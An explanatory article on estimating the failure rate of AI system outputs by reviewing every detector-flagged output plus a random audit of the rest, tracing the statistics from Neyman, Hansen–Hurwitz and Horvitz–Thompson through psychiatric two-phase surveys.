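# Estimating a failure rate by reviewing every flagged output and a random sample of the rest

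## The design: review every flagged output and a random share of the rest

Reviewing every flagged output and a random sample of the rest lets people estimate how often something goes wrong in a collection too large to check item by item. An automatic test runs on the whole collection and flags a small part as suspicious. People read everything flagged and a random sample of the remainder, and a weighted sum of the two results estimates the failure rate of the whole. Survey statisticians worked out most of the mathematics between the 1930s and the 1950s. Psychiatrists later used a similar plan to count cases of illness in populations too large to interview, and in the 2020s researchers began using it to measure how often AI systems produce bad output.

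Operators of AI systems need such measurements because testing before release covers only part of what a system does in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives three reasons to keep measuring after release: to check that a system works reliably under real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs (the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions), and to notice unexpected consequences when the system enters a new setting. The report mostly lists unsolved problems, gathered from three workshops and 87 papers. People may not be able to read outputs as fast as large-scale systems produce them. Correct labels for real outputs often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. The report also leaves open how to balance automated monitoring against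 monitoring that people validate. The two-part review is one answer to that question for the narrow task of counting failures.

### Two strata and one equation

An *output* is whatever unit the operator wants to judge, such as a chatbot's answer, a whole conversation or a transcript of an AI agent's work. The *detector* is an automatic check, such as a keyword filter, a trained classifier or another language model, that scores every output. Outputs that score above a chosen threshold are *flagged*; all others are *unflagged*. The detector flags some acceptable outputs and misses some failures. A *review* is an expensive human judgment of one output, which we assume for now is correct. The *failure rate* is the share of all outputs, including those nobody reads, that a review would judge to be failures.

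Flagged and unflagged outputs form two *strata*, the statistician's word for groups that do not overlap and together make up the whole. Write W₁ for the share of outputs in the flagged stratum and p₁ for the failure rate inside it, and W₀ and p₀ for the same two quantities in the unflagged stratum. The overall failure rate is then

p = W₁ · p₁ + W₀ · p₀

This holds exactly, however good or bad the detector is. With a useless detector, p₁ and p₀ come out about the same.

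Suppose the log of an AI system holds 1,000,000 outputs, divided like this:

| Stratum | Outputs | Share of log (W) | Failures | Failure rate (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 2% | 6,000 | 30% |
| Unflagged | 980,000 | 98% | 1,960 | 0.2% |
| Whole log | 1,000,000 | 100% | 7,960 | 0.796% |

The equation gives 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.002 = 0.00796. At first, the operator knows only the sizes of the strata and must review outputs to find the failures.

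The share of outputs flagged cannot replace this review as a measure of the failure rate, because it depends heavily on how the detector is set up and can change a great deal while the failure rate stays the same. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, describes an experiment in which the same threshold flagged anywhere from 0.9% to 41.0% of outputs, depending on how the researchers configured the system, though their method of extracting scores had limitations.

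### What the flagged outputs alone establish

An operator who reviews all 20,000 flagged outputs finds 6,000 failures. That 30% failure rate applies only to outputs selected for looking bad, and it is almost 38 times the true overall rate. Dividing the 6,000 failures by all 1,000,000 outputs gives 0.6%, which is a lower bound because it assumes that no unflagged output failed. In this example, 1,960 unflagged outputs failed, about a quarter of all failures. They make up this much of the total because there are 49 times as many unflagged outputs as flagged ones, even though unflagged outputs fail 150 times less often.

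The ceiling is 98.6%, because if every unflagged output were a failure, the log would contain 986,000 failures. The flagged reviews don't rule this out. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls this partial identification, meaning that the data and the assumptions confine a quantity to a range without settling its value. With no assumptions, the range for a rate is as wide as the share of outcomes that nobody observed, here 98 percentage points. More data of the same kind would not narrow it. A log ten times as long, with the same proportion flagged and every flag reviewed, would still give a range of 0.6% to 98.6%.

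No sensible operator would believe a figure near 98.6%, and statisticians have long complained that worst-case bounds give implausible results. Manski recounts that in 1954 the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a related worst-case treatment of surveys with missing answers, and that Cochran later judged the results too large to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) likewise reports that Cochran tried such bounds in 1953 and gave them up as too conservative.

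The complaint is fair, but any narrower answer requires an assumption about p₀, the failure rate among unflagged outputs. The overall failure rate is 0.6% if unflagged outputs never fail and 30% if they fail as often as flagged ones. It is more defensible to assume only that they fail no more often than flagged ones, but that still allows any rate from 0.6% to 30%, a fiftyfold range. All three assumptions are guesses, because the operator has not read any unflagged outputs.

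### The random audit

So the operator reads some. A *random audit* is the review of unflagged outputs drawn at random with a known probability. Let the audit take 5,000 of the 980,000. Each unflagged output then has a 1 in 196 chance of selection (its *inclusion probability*), and each one that the reviewers read stands for 196: itself and 195 others that nobody reads. On average the audit contains 10 failures, which stand for 1,960. If the reviewers find k failures, the estimate of the overall rate is

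(6,000 + 196 · k) / 1,000,000

With k = 10, the estimate is 0.796%. k varies by chance, and each failure added or removed shifts the estimate by about 0.02 percentage points. In about 96 audits out of 100, k would fall between 4 and 16 and the estimate between 0.68% and 0.91%, a much narrower range than 0.6% to 98.6%. Over all possible samples, the estimate averages out to the true rate. The flagged stratum, which statisticians call a *take-all stratum*, adds nothing to the scatter because the reviewers read all of it.

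The weights are essential. An operator who ignores them and divides the roughly 6,010 failures by the 25,000 reviews gets 24%, which is the failure rate among reviewed outputs, not among all outputs.

Random selection is just as essential, even though reading 5,000 outputs that mostly look fine can seem wasteful. Suppose a reviewer instead searches the unflagged stratum for suspicious items, reads 5,000 of them and finds 40 failures. Those real failures raise the floor from 0.6% to 0.604%, but multiplying them by 196 gives 7,840 failures, four times the number in the stratum. The result depends on how well the reviewer spots failures, and no calculation can correct for that. Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, called this kind of sample a judgment sample and wrote that, for estimating how common an error is, it is "worth no more than the reputation of the man that signs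 the report". With a probability sample, the statistician can calculate the uncertainty of the result from the draw itself.

Unread outputs are missing data, like those in the previous section. Analysts often assume that the outcomes they cannot see are missing at random, meaning that whether an outcome is visible does not depend on what it is. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible, and the only exception scientists agree on is perhaps an ideal randomized experiment. A random audit also justifies the assumption within the unflagged stratum, because chance alone determines which of those outputs go unread. In a flagged-only review, the detector determines which outputs go unread. A detector is useful to the extent that its flags depend on the outcome, so a useful detector violates the assumption.

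An operator can start sampling before the log is complete by drawing a random number for each unflagged output as the system produces it. Deming describes the same approach for frames of indefinite size, where each unit has a fixed probability of selection as it turns up. For a shipload of ore, he recommends sampling from the conveyor belt during loading instead of from whatever lies exposed on top.

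An audit of a mental-health chatbot came fairly close to the full design. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a product of Slingshot AI, which employs several of the researchers. They counted a conversation as a failure if the user disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm and received no crisis resources. A language model acted as the detector and flagged 800 conversations. Ash's own safety classifier had already picked up 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and found three failures, which is 0.38% of the flagged conversations and means that the failure rate across all 20,000 was at least 0.015%.

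Clinicians also carried out a blinded review of 600 conversations drawn at random from all 20,000. They found no failures, which puts the overall rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. This figure is an upper limit for the whole collection, while 0.38% is the failure rate among flagged conversations only, so Stamatis and colleagues' remark that the two are of the same order of magnitude means little. The random sample was also small for a failure this rare. If the true rate were 0.015%, a sample of 600 would have less than a 10% chance of containing any failures.

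### Finding failures and counting them

People review outputs to find and fix failures and to learn how many there are. Both purposes need the same reviewers' time. In the running example, reviewers find about one failure per three or four flagged outputs but only one per 500 outputs in the random audit, so anyone who judges the work by failures caught will want to cancel the audit.

The US Internal Revenue Service keeps the two purposes apart. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the agency's operational audits are meant to bring in money, so they favor returns with a high predicted chance of a large correction. A separate program audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. The agency leaves the operational results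 out of this estimate. Critics object that the random audits burden honest taxpayers, and the sample has been shrinking.

Henderson and colleagues replayed past tax audits and found that always choosing the returns with the highest predicted yield did well on revenue but produced substantially biased estimates of the tax owed on unaudited returns. Even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias.

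The flagged-plus-random design can combine both kinds of review in one estimate if two conditions hold. Reviewers must read every flagged output, or a random share of them, so that nobody hand-picks further within the flagged stratum. They must also check for the same failures, with the same care, in flagged and unflagged outputs. The tax agency's operational audits concentrate on specific issues, while its research audits go through a return almost line by line, so combining their results would mix two different measures. A reviewer who reads flagged outputs carefully but skims the random sample creates a similar mismatch between p₁ and p₀.

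AI companies do not generally meet the first condition. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people read about 50 of them, after automated filtering and summarizing. Reading 50 transcripts chosen this way may well turn up the worst incidents, but it cannot be used to estimate p₁, let alone p₀.

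Counting failures takes a lot of work when they are rare. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an attempt to measure what share of true violations a scanner flagged in transcripts of AI agents taking tests. The researchers expected a plain random sample to contain few violations, so they aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test. They still had trouble reaching their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates had wide confidence intervals.

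### The log and the process behind it

The figure of 0.796% applies to one log. An operator may want it to decide how many users to notify or how many outputs to correct. But operators often want to know how frequently the system fails in general, including next month.

Deming called studies of the first sort enumerative and studies of the second sort analytic. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field, traces the distinction to his work with Stephan in 1940. An enumerative study guides action on the material at hand, as when a buyer assays a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it. An analytic study guides action on the process that produced the material. For example, a farmer might compare two varieties of wheat to decide which to plant in future. Deming's test is whether a complete count would answer the question. Reviewing all 1,000,000 outputs would answer the enumerative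 question but leave the analytic one open.

Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from chance. If the system produced each output independently, with an unchanging failure probability of 0.796%, logs of this length would contain 7,960 failures on average, with a standard deviation of about 89. Even a complete review would therefore estimate that probability with a standard error of about 0.009 percentage points, which is small compared with the error of about 0.06 points from the random audit.

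This difference can change a conclusion when the list of items is shorter. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement about the statistics of AI testing, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has the larger uncertainty, and some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

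The calculation above assumes that the system doesn't change, but operators replace models, rewrite instructions and gain new kinds of users. The uncertainty from such changes is the larger part of the total, and no formula can calculate it. Deming held that no statistical method extrapolates beyond the conditions of a study, and that doing so requires knowledge of the subject. For an AI operator, that means knowing what has changed since the log was made and auditing again when something has.

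## 1934 to 1952: the unbiased estimator and the division of a sample among strata

The estimate of 0.796% in the running example relies on results that survey statisticians published between 1934 and 1952, while working on censuses, household surveys and postal questionnaires that many people never returned. When that work began, statisticians still disagreed about whether samples should be chosen at random.

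### Chance against careful choice

In the 1920s many statisticians considered random sampling and *purposive selection* equally good. In purposive selection, the investigator picks groups of people whose averages match those of the whole population. The Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani tried it when they had to clear out the records of the 1921 census and wanted to keep about 15% of them for later research. They chose 29 of the 214 districts so that the averages of seven characteristics came close to the national figures. The averages of other characteristics often differed from the national figures, and the distributions matched even less well.

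Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, traced the trouble to the assumption behind Gini and Galvani's estimate, which is generally unbiased only if the quantity of interest has a straight-line relation to the matching characteristics. He plotted average income against the birth rate, one of the seven characteristics, for the Italian districts, and the relation was far from a straight line. He also made up four small populations of nine districts each. The relation was a straight line in the first and increasingly bent in the other three. As the bend increased, the errors of the purposive estimate mostly grew, while the errors of an estimate from stratified random sampling stayed the same.

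Neyman admitted that a different example could have favored the purposive estimate, but he objected that nobody can know how accurate it is, because only an extensive inquiry could test the assumption. He proposed calling a sampling method representative only if the statistician can compute a range from every possible sample and know how often such ranges will miss the true value, whatever the population. Random sampling meets this condition, but purposive selection does not. According to Fienberg and Tanur (1995), in *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, this argument discredited purposive selection, although they think traces of it survive in quota sampling.

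An operator of an AI system can easily repeat the Italian mistake, for instance by picking 5,000 unflagged outputs that match the log in average length, mix of topics and mix of languages. Nobody can tell from such a sample how far its failure rate is from the log's.

Neyman also preferred many small units to a few large ones. He compared sampling very few, very large districts to staking £100 on a single even bet. With a hundred £1 bets instead, the gain or loss will almost certainly stay below £15 or £20. Similarly, 5,000 outputs taken from 50 heavy users count as 50 draws, not 5,000, and the estimate will be much less accurate if failures tend to cluster by user.

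The sample must also be drawn at random, rather than at fixed intervals. Neyman (1952), in *Lectures and Conferences on Mathematical Statistics and Probability*, describes a survey that took every fifth or tenth house in a few villages. The investigators then discovered that house No. 1 always belonged to the squire. Taking every 196th output from a log carries a similar risk if a scheduled job writes to the log at regular intervals.

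### The standard error of the running example

Stratified random sampling, with a separate random draw from each stratum, extends the weighted sum of the running example to any number of strata. Let stratum h contain Nₕ outputs, a share Wₕ of the log, and let reviewers read nₕ of them and find a failure rate of p̂ₕ. The estimate and its variance are

p̂ = Σ Wₕ · p̂ₕ

V(p̂) = Σ Wₕ² · (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) · Sₕ² / nₕ

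Sₕ is the standard deviation within stratum h. When each output either fails or does not, Sₕ² equals pₕ(1 − pₕ), apart from a correction that is negligible for large strata. The standard error is the square root of V(p̂).

The factor 1 − nₕ/Nₕ is the fraction of the stratum left unreviewed, which is zero in a take-all stratum. Neyman noted that counting every stratum in full would make the estimate exact but would no longer be sampling.

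With 20,000 flagged reviews and 5,000 random audits, the flagged term is therefore zero. The unflagged term is

0.98² × (1 − 5,000/980,000) × (0.002 × 0.998) / 5,000 = 0.000000381

and its square root is 0.00062, or about 0.062 percentage points. To cut that in half, the operator would need roughly 20,000 audits, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number.

This calculation uses the true p₀, which the operator doesn't know. In practice the operator puts in the rate from the audit itself, k failures out of 5,000, so the reported standard error changes along with the estimate:

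| Failures in the audit (k) | Estimated failure rate | Estimated standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.698% | 0.044 |
| 9 | 0.776% | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.796% | 0.062 |
| 11 | 0.816% | 0.065 |
| 15 | 0.894% | 0.076 |
| 20 | 0.992% | 0.087 |

The standard error is approximately the effect of a single audited failure, 0.0196 points, times the square root of k, the number of audited failures. If k is low by chance, both the estimate and its standard error are too low. At k = 0 the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the sample could have missed failures, so the operator needs an exact interval instead.

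### Dividing a fixed number of reviews

Before Neyman, the usual advice was to sample every stratum in proportion to its size. He pointed out that this takes too many items from uniform strata and too few from varied ones. If all the items in a stratum are alike, reviewing one is enough.

Suppose the operator can afford n reviews. When we multiply out the variance formula, only the sum of Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ depends on how the operator divides them. Write T for the sum of WₕSₕ over all strata. Neyman's derivation uses an identity, which anyone can check by expanding the square:

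Σ Wₕ²Sₕ² / nₕ = T²/n + Σ nₕ · (WₕSₕ/nₕ − T/n)²

The term T²/n is the same for every division of the n reviews. The other term is a sum of squares, so it cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero when WₕSₕ/nₕ equals T/n in every stratum. The best division is therefore

nₕ = n · WₕSₕ / T

*Neyman allocation* divides the reviews among strata in proportion to each stratum's size times its standard deviation. Occasionally the formula gives a stratum more reviews than it has items. The operator then reviews every item in that stratum and divides the remaining reviews among the others by the same rule.

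In the running example, S is 0.458 among flagged outputs and 0.0447 among unflagged ones, so WS is 0.0092 and 0.0438. The flagged stratum should therefore get 17% of the reviews, although it makes up only 2% of the log. With 25,000 reviews, that means about 4,300 flagged outputs and 20,700 unflagged ones. Reading every flagged output would make the estimate less accurate for the same number of reviews, though it may still be useful for finding and fixing failures. Under the formula, the flagged stratum should be read in full only when the total exceeds about 115,500 reviews.

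Here one stratum's standard deviation is ten times the other's, and with 25,000 reviews the variance under Neyman allocation is less than half the variance under proportional sampling. The textbook chapter *Stratification* reports that the gain from Neyman allocation is generally small and that proportional sampling is more common in practice. That may be fair for surveys of rents or incomes, where the strata differ only moderately in spread.

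The Russian statistician Tschuprow (also spelled Chuprov or Tchouproff) had published the same allocation in 1923, and Neyman's 1934 paper didn't cite him. Two British statisticians, Greenwood and Isserlis, had already accused Neyman in 1927 of ignoring Tschuprow's earlier work on other sampling formulas. Isserlis took part in the discussion of the 1934 paper but missed the new omission. Fienberg and Tanur call it an oversight, and Lusinchi (2020), in *Chuprov and Neyman*, likewise concludes that Neyman rediscovered the formulas without knowing of Tschuprow's. A statistician noticed the overlap in 1950 and wrote to Neyman, who published a "Recognition of priority" in 1952. *Optimal dynamic sample allocation among strata* credits Fienberg and Tanur with tracing the idea back further, to Gram in 1883. Fienberg and Tanur think Neyman's version caught on because he showed people how to run a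 survey, whereas Tschuprow's papers were abstract and far from practical use.

### Allocating without knowing the answer

The formula requires the standard deviations, and Neyman told his audience that anyone who knew those would probably know the averages too and have no need to sample. This is almost literally true for failures. Because S is the square root of p(1 − p), the operator would have to know the failure rates that the reviews are supposed to measure in order to divide the reviews perfectly.

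Neyman suggested estimating the spread within each stratum from the previous year's survey, since the spread changes less from year to year than the average does. Failing that, he recommended a small pilot of perhaps 20 to 30 units per stratum. He had mixed results with pilots in a survey of Polish workers drawn from census records. One large stratum that everyone had believed to be uniform varied a great deal. The committee attributed this to bad luck and raised the pilot there from 15 units to 34. The larger pilot confirmed the result and did no harm, because the survey needed some 300 more units from that stratum anyway. The committee had also expected three small strata to vary widely, and kept enlarging the pilot when they did not. The pilot used 33, 21 and 61 units from strata that in the end needed only 5, 3 and 18, which left fewer units for the rest of the country.

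A pilot of this size is useless when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.2%, 30 unflagged outputs have a 94% chance of containing no failures. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would assign no reviews to the stratum that holds a quarter of the failures. A cautious guess works better, even if it is inaccurate. If the operator guesses that 0.5% of unflagged outputs fail when the true figure is 0.2%, the formula assigns about 2,900 reviews to the flagged stratum instead of 4,300, and the variance rises by only about 3%. *Optimal dynamic sample allocation among strata* cites Cochran's textbook for the general point that small changes near the best division hardly affect the variance.

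A larger problem is that the best division for one kind of failure may be poor for another. A detector built to find dangerous medical advice may separate those failures sharply but be useless for finding invented citations. Neyman's team in Poland studied several characteristics at once and divided the sample to suit the one they considered most important, the number of workers who could be insured. This worked reasonably well for the other characteristics because their standard deviations tended to be large in the same strata. However, Neyman warned that a badly chosen allocation can be worse than a proportional one, and he advised proportional sampling when nobody can say in advance which questions the data will be used to answer.

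### When some reviews cost more

Flagged outputs may take longer to read, for example because the detector tends to flag long transcripts. Let a review in stratum h cost cₕ, and let the total budget be C, so that the costs nₕcₕ add up to C. The earlier argument still works if each stratum's weight in the identity is nₕcₕ instead of nₕ:

Σ Wₕ²Sₕ² / nₕ = A²C + Σ nₕcₕ · (WₕSₕ/(nₕ√cₕ) − A)²,  where A = (Σ WₕSₕ√cₕ) / C

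Once again the first term on the right is fixed and the second can be made zero, this time by choosing

nₕ = WₕSₕ / (A√cₕ)

The best number of reviews in each stratum is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per review. If a flagged output costs four times as much to review as an unflagged one, the best ratio of flagged to unflagged reviews is half what it would be if the costs were equal. With a budget that would cover 25,000 unflagged reviews, the best division would then be about 1,840 flagged outputs and 17,600 unflagged ones.

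Neyman had in mind surveys of both town and country, where interviewers spend more time traveling between farms than between city apartments. He added that the true costs are known only after the survey, so they are worth recording for the next one.

### When the stratum sizes are estimates

Everything so far assumes that the operator knows how large the strata are. In April 1937, at a conference in Washington, the economist Milton Friedman described to Neyman a study in which the sizes were unknown. The investigators were studying how American families spent their money and wanted to stratify by income, but had no figures for how many families fell into each income class. Asking a family about its income was cheap, while a full account of its spending took a long and expensive interview. The investigators therefore planned to ask a large random sample about income and then interview a smaller,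 stratified sample about spending. Friedman asked how large each sample should be.

Neyman had no answer that day. He published one in 1938, in a paper that his *Lectures* reprint in full, and he called the method *double sampling*. In the terms of an AI log, the detector scores a random sample of n′ outputs, which gives an estimate of each stratum's share. Reviewers then read nₕ outputs from each stratum. The overall estimate is the sum of estimated shares times estimated failure rates, and for a very large population its variance has two parts:

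V = Σ [Wₕ² + Wₕ(1 − Wₕ)/n′] · Sₕ²/nₕ + (1/n′) · Σ Wₕ(pₕ − p)²

The first part comes from reading only some of the outputs in each stratum, and it is slightly larger than in ordinary stratified sampling because the shares are uncertain. The second part comes from the shares alone. If the first sample contains too many flagged outputs, the estimate is too high, and this error grows as the strata differ more in their failure rates.

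For a log of N outputs, the 1/n′ in the second part becomes approximately 1/n′ − 1/N. The second part is therefore zero when the detector has scored the whole log (n′ = N), because the operator then counts the outputs in each stratum instead of estimating how many there are. If the detector had scored only 100,000 of the million outputs, the second part alone would give a standard error of about 0.013 percentage points. If it had scored only 10,000, the standard error would be about 0.042 points.

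The cheap first sample also uses money that could have paid for expensive measurements. In one of Neyman's examples, with three strata, the expensive measurement cost only four times as much as the cheap one, and double sampling had a variance about 6% higher than spending the whole budget on a plain random sample. When he made the expensive measurement 40 times as costly and kept the same strata, the plain sample's variance was 46% higher than that of double sampling. In a third example he returned to the original costs but moved the strata further apart, and double sampling did better by about 15%.

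He also derived the best ratio of the first sample's size to the second's, which is (B/T) · √(cost of a review / cost of a score), where B² is the sum of Wₕ(pₕ − p)². In the running example, B/T is about 0.79. At that value, an operator with 25,000 reviews divided well among the strata makes the best use of money by scoring the entire log if a review costs at least 2,600 times as much as a score. A keyword filter easily meets that condition, but a large language model reading long transcripts may not.

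### People who do not return the form

The design with a take-all stratum came from a different problem, nonresponse in postal surveys. These surveys are cheap, but many people never answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Collecting more postal replies does not correct for this difference. In *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946), Hansen and Hurwitz proposed mailing more forms than the survey needed, using every form that came back, and sending interviewers to a random sample of the people who had not replied.

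Suppose they mail n forms, n₁ people answer and n₀ do not, and interviewers visit m of those n₀ people. Let ȳ₁ be the average among those who answered and ȳ₀ the average among those whom the interviewers visited. The estimate is

ȳ = (n₁ · ȳ₁ + n₀ · ȳ₀) / n

Flagged outputs correspond to the people who answered, unflagged outputs to the people who did not, and the random audit to the interviews. With n = 1,000,000, n₁ · ȳ₁ is the 6,000 failures among the flagged outputs. With m = 5,000 and k failures in the audit, n₀ · ȳ₀ is 980,000 · k/5,000, or 196 · k. The result is (6,000 + 196 · k)/1,000,000, the same estimate as in the running example. The one statistical difference is that a mailing usually goes to a sample of the population, which adds sampling error, whereas a detector can score every output in the log.

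The two cases differ more in cost. A completed postal form costs almost nothing to use once it has arrived, so a survey would use all of them. A flagged output still needs a full human review, and the 20,000 flagged reviews in the running example are four fifths of the work. The reason for taking everything in the first group is therefore much weaker for an AI log than for a postal survey.

Hansen and Hurwitz also showed how to plan when nobody knows how many people will answer. They calculated a maximum number of forms to mail that applied at any response rate, and chose the number of interviews after the forms had come back. An operator can likewise choose the size of the random audit after the detector has run, since nobody can tell from the number of flags which unflagged outputs the draw will pick.

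Statistical agencies still use the method. In *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel trace the practice of following up a random sample of nonrespondents to the 1946 paper. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey in two states that received about 53,000 responses, at response rates of 27% and 39%. The researchers then sampled 1,300 of the nonrespondents, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got replies from more than 90%. They call the combined sample virtually unbiased. In the state with the lower response rate, however, the people who still didn't reply could represent up to about 7% of everyone who received a form, and the survey contains no information about them.

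### The general estimator

By 1952 statisticians had separate formulas for many kinds of sample. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave one that covers designs in which different items have different chances of selection. Let yᵢ be 1 if a review would judge output i to be a failure and 0 otherwise, and let πᵢ be its inclusion probability. The estimated failure rate is

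p̂ = (1/N) · Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the reviewed outputs

Each reviewed output counts as 1/πᵢ outputs, which is why people call this *inverse-probability weighting*. In the running example, πᵢ is 1 for flagged outputs and 1/196 for unflagged ones.

The proof that this estimate is unbiased takes only a few lines. Let δᵢ be 1 if the draw selects output i and 0 if it does not. We can then write the estimate as a sum over the entire log, in which unselected outputs contribute nothing:

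p̂ = (1/N) · Σ δᵢ · yᵢ/πᵢ

The yᵢ are fixed facts about the log, and so are the πᵢ. Only the δᵢ depend on chance, and the average value of δᵢ over all possible draws is πᵢ, by the definition of πᵢ. The average value of the estimate is therefore

E(p̂) = (1/N) · Σ πᵢ · yᵢ/πᵢ = (1/N) · Σ yᵢ = p

The proof doesn't depend on the detector's accuracy, because the detector's flags influence the πᵢ, which cancel. A bad detector makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the detector flagged 20,000 outputs at random, both strata would fail at 0.796%, and the same 25,000 reviews would still give 0.796% on average, but the standard error would double to about 0.12 percentage points.

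The cancellation works only if every πᵢ is above zero. If nobody audits the unflagged stratum, its outputs have πᵢ = 0, their terms drop out of the sum, and the estimate becomes the 0.6% floor. An audit that seems complete can also miss a smaller set of outputs. Users may have deleted some before the draw, or the log may contain languages that no reviewer reads. If these outputs make up 1% of the log, the failure rate is uncertain by one percentage point, which is more than the rate itself in the running example. Weighting cannot correct for them, but the operator can report that range separately or restrict the estimate to outputs that reviewers can reach.

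The probabilities must also be the ones the draw actually used. A team that stops auditing once it has found "enough" failures, or adds audits on days that look bad, makes the chances of selection depend on the results. The nominal 1/196 is then wrong, and the proof no longer applies.

A common variant, the Hájek estimator, divides the weighted number of failures by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

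p̂ = (Σ yᵢ/πᵢ) / (Σ 1/πᵢ), both summed over the reviewed outputs

If the operator draws exactly 5,000 audits, the weights add up to 20,000 + 5,000 × 196 = 1,000,000 and the two versions agree. They differ when the operator decides whether to audit each unflagged output separately as the system produces it, with a 1 in 196 chance each time, because the number of audits then varies. If the operator ends up with 5,100 audits, the weights add up to 1,019,600. If every output in the log were a failure, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate would then be an impossible 102%, while the Hájek estimate would be exactly 100%. However, the Hájek version has a slight bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

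The choice between the two versions hardly matters when failures are rare. With independent draws in the running example, both have a standard error of about 0.062 percentage points. The Hájek version is, if anything, very slightly worse, because it divides the exact count of 6,000 flagged failures by a total that varies from sample to sample. An operator who knows the stratum sizes can avoid this by multiplying the failure rate among the 5,100 audited outputs by the 980,000 unflagged outputs, adding the 6,000, and dividing by the known total number of outputs. With 10 failures in the audit, that gives 0.792%.

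## 1970 to 2004: whether screening pays and whether to review every flagged case

Psychiatric epidemiologists faced the same problem with people in place of outputs. They wanted to know the *prevalence* of a disorder, the share of a population that has it, and many of the disorders they studied were rare. A psychiatrist's diagnosis was expensive, while a questionnaire was cheap but often wrong. In many surveys, they therefore gave a questionnaire to a large sample and had psychiatrists interview some of the people it flagged and some of those it did not. This is Neyman's double sampling, with the questionnaire as the detector and the psychiatrist as the reviewer.

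The designers of these psychiatric surveys had to decide whether the questionnaire saved enough money to justify a second phase, and how many of the flagged people a psychiatrist should see. In *A double sampling scheme for estimating from binomial data with misclassifications*, Tenenbein (1970) drew the subsample for the expensive test at random from everyone, regardless of their result on the cheap test. Psychiatric surveys usually took a larger share of the flagged people than of the rest, so their designers needed a rule for how much larger.

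### The best share of each group to interview

The survey statistician J. N. K. Rao (1973) published such a rule in *On Double Sampling for Stratification and Analytical Surveys*. Suppose a survey screens n′ people at a cost of c′ each. A psychiatrist then interviews a fraction vₕ of the people who fall into stratum h, at a cost of cₕ each. The investigators fix these fractions before they know how many people each stratum will contain, so they can only predict the average cost:

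C = n′ · (c′ + Σ cₕvₕWₕ)

As in Neyman's formula for double sampling, B² is the variance between strata, the sum of Wₕ(pₕ − p)². For a very large population, the variance of the estimated prevalence is

V = (1/n′) · (B² + Σ WₕSₕ²/vₕ)

Screening more people reduces both parts of V. Interviewing a larger share of them reduces only the second part.

Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, points out for ordinary stratified sampling that getting the smallest variance for a fixed cost and getting the smallest cost for a fixed variance are the same problem, because both come down to minimizing the product of the two. The same approach works here, and n′ cancels out of the product:

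V · C = (B² + Σ WₕSₕ²/vₕ) · (c′ + Σ cₕvₕWₕ)

Each term in the first bracket has a partner in the second. B² pairs with c′, and WₕSₕ²/vₕ pairs with cₕvₕWₕ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which Cochran credits Stuart with applying to such problems in 1954, puts a floor under a product of this kind. To find the floor, multiply each term by its partner, take the square roots, add them up and square the total. The vₕ cancel within each pair, which leaves

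V · C ≥ (B√c′ + Σ WₕSₕ√cₕ)²

No choice of fractions can get below the right-hand side. The product reaches it when every term in the second bracket is the same multiple of its partner in the first. For stratum h that means cₕvₕ²/Sₕ² = c′/B², so the best fraction is

vₕ = (Sₕ/B) · √(c′/cₕ)

The psychiatrist should interview a larger share of a stratum when its members differ more from one another, and a smaller share when interviews are expensive compared with screening. The share should also be smaller when B is large, meaning that the strata have very different rates of illness. The survey then gains more from learning the exact size of each stratum, so more of the money should go to screening.

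The formula gives a fraction above 1 when interviews cost so little compared with screening that the best plan would be to interview more people in a stratum than the screening has found. Since that is impossible, the psychiatrist interviews everyone found in that stratum. The fractions for the other strata then need recalculating with the same formula, after adding the fully interviewed stratum's variance term WₕSₕ² to B² and its cost cₕWₕ to c′.

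In an invented survey, the questionnaire flags 20% of people. 30% of the flagged group are ill, compared with 2% of the unflagged group, and one interview costs as much as ten questionnaires. B is then 0.112. The formula gives a fraction of 1.29 for the flagged group, which is more than 1, so the psychiatrist should interview everyone in it. The recalculated fraction for the unflagged group is 33%.

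Sedransk and Treder (1993), in *Double sampling for stratification*, compared Rao's rule with proportional allocation, optimal allocation and a simple random sample. They also examined how a wrong guess about an important design parameter worsens the choice of sample sizes. This is a concern because Rao's rule, like Neyman's, needs the rates that the survey is meant to estimate.

### Whether the questionnaire is worth having

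If the invented survey's budget covers 1,000 interviews when nothing is spent on questionnaires, a simple random sample of that size would include about 76 ill people and give a standard error of 0.84 percentage points for the estimated prevalence of 7.6%. With the same money, the two-phase survey could screen about 1,780 people and interview 355 who were flagged and 467 who were not. The interviews would identify about 116 ill people, and the standard error would be 0.76 points.

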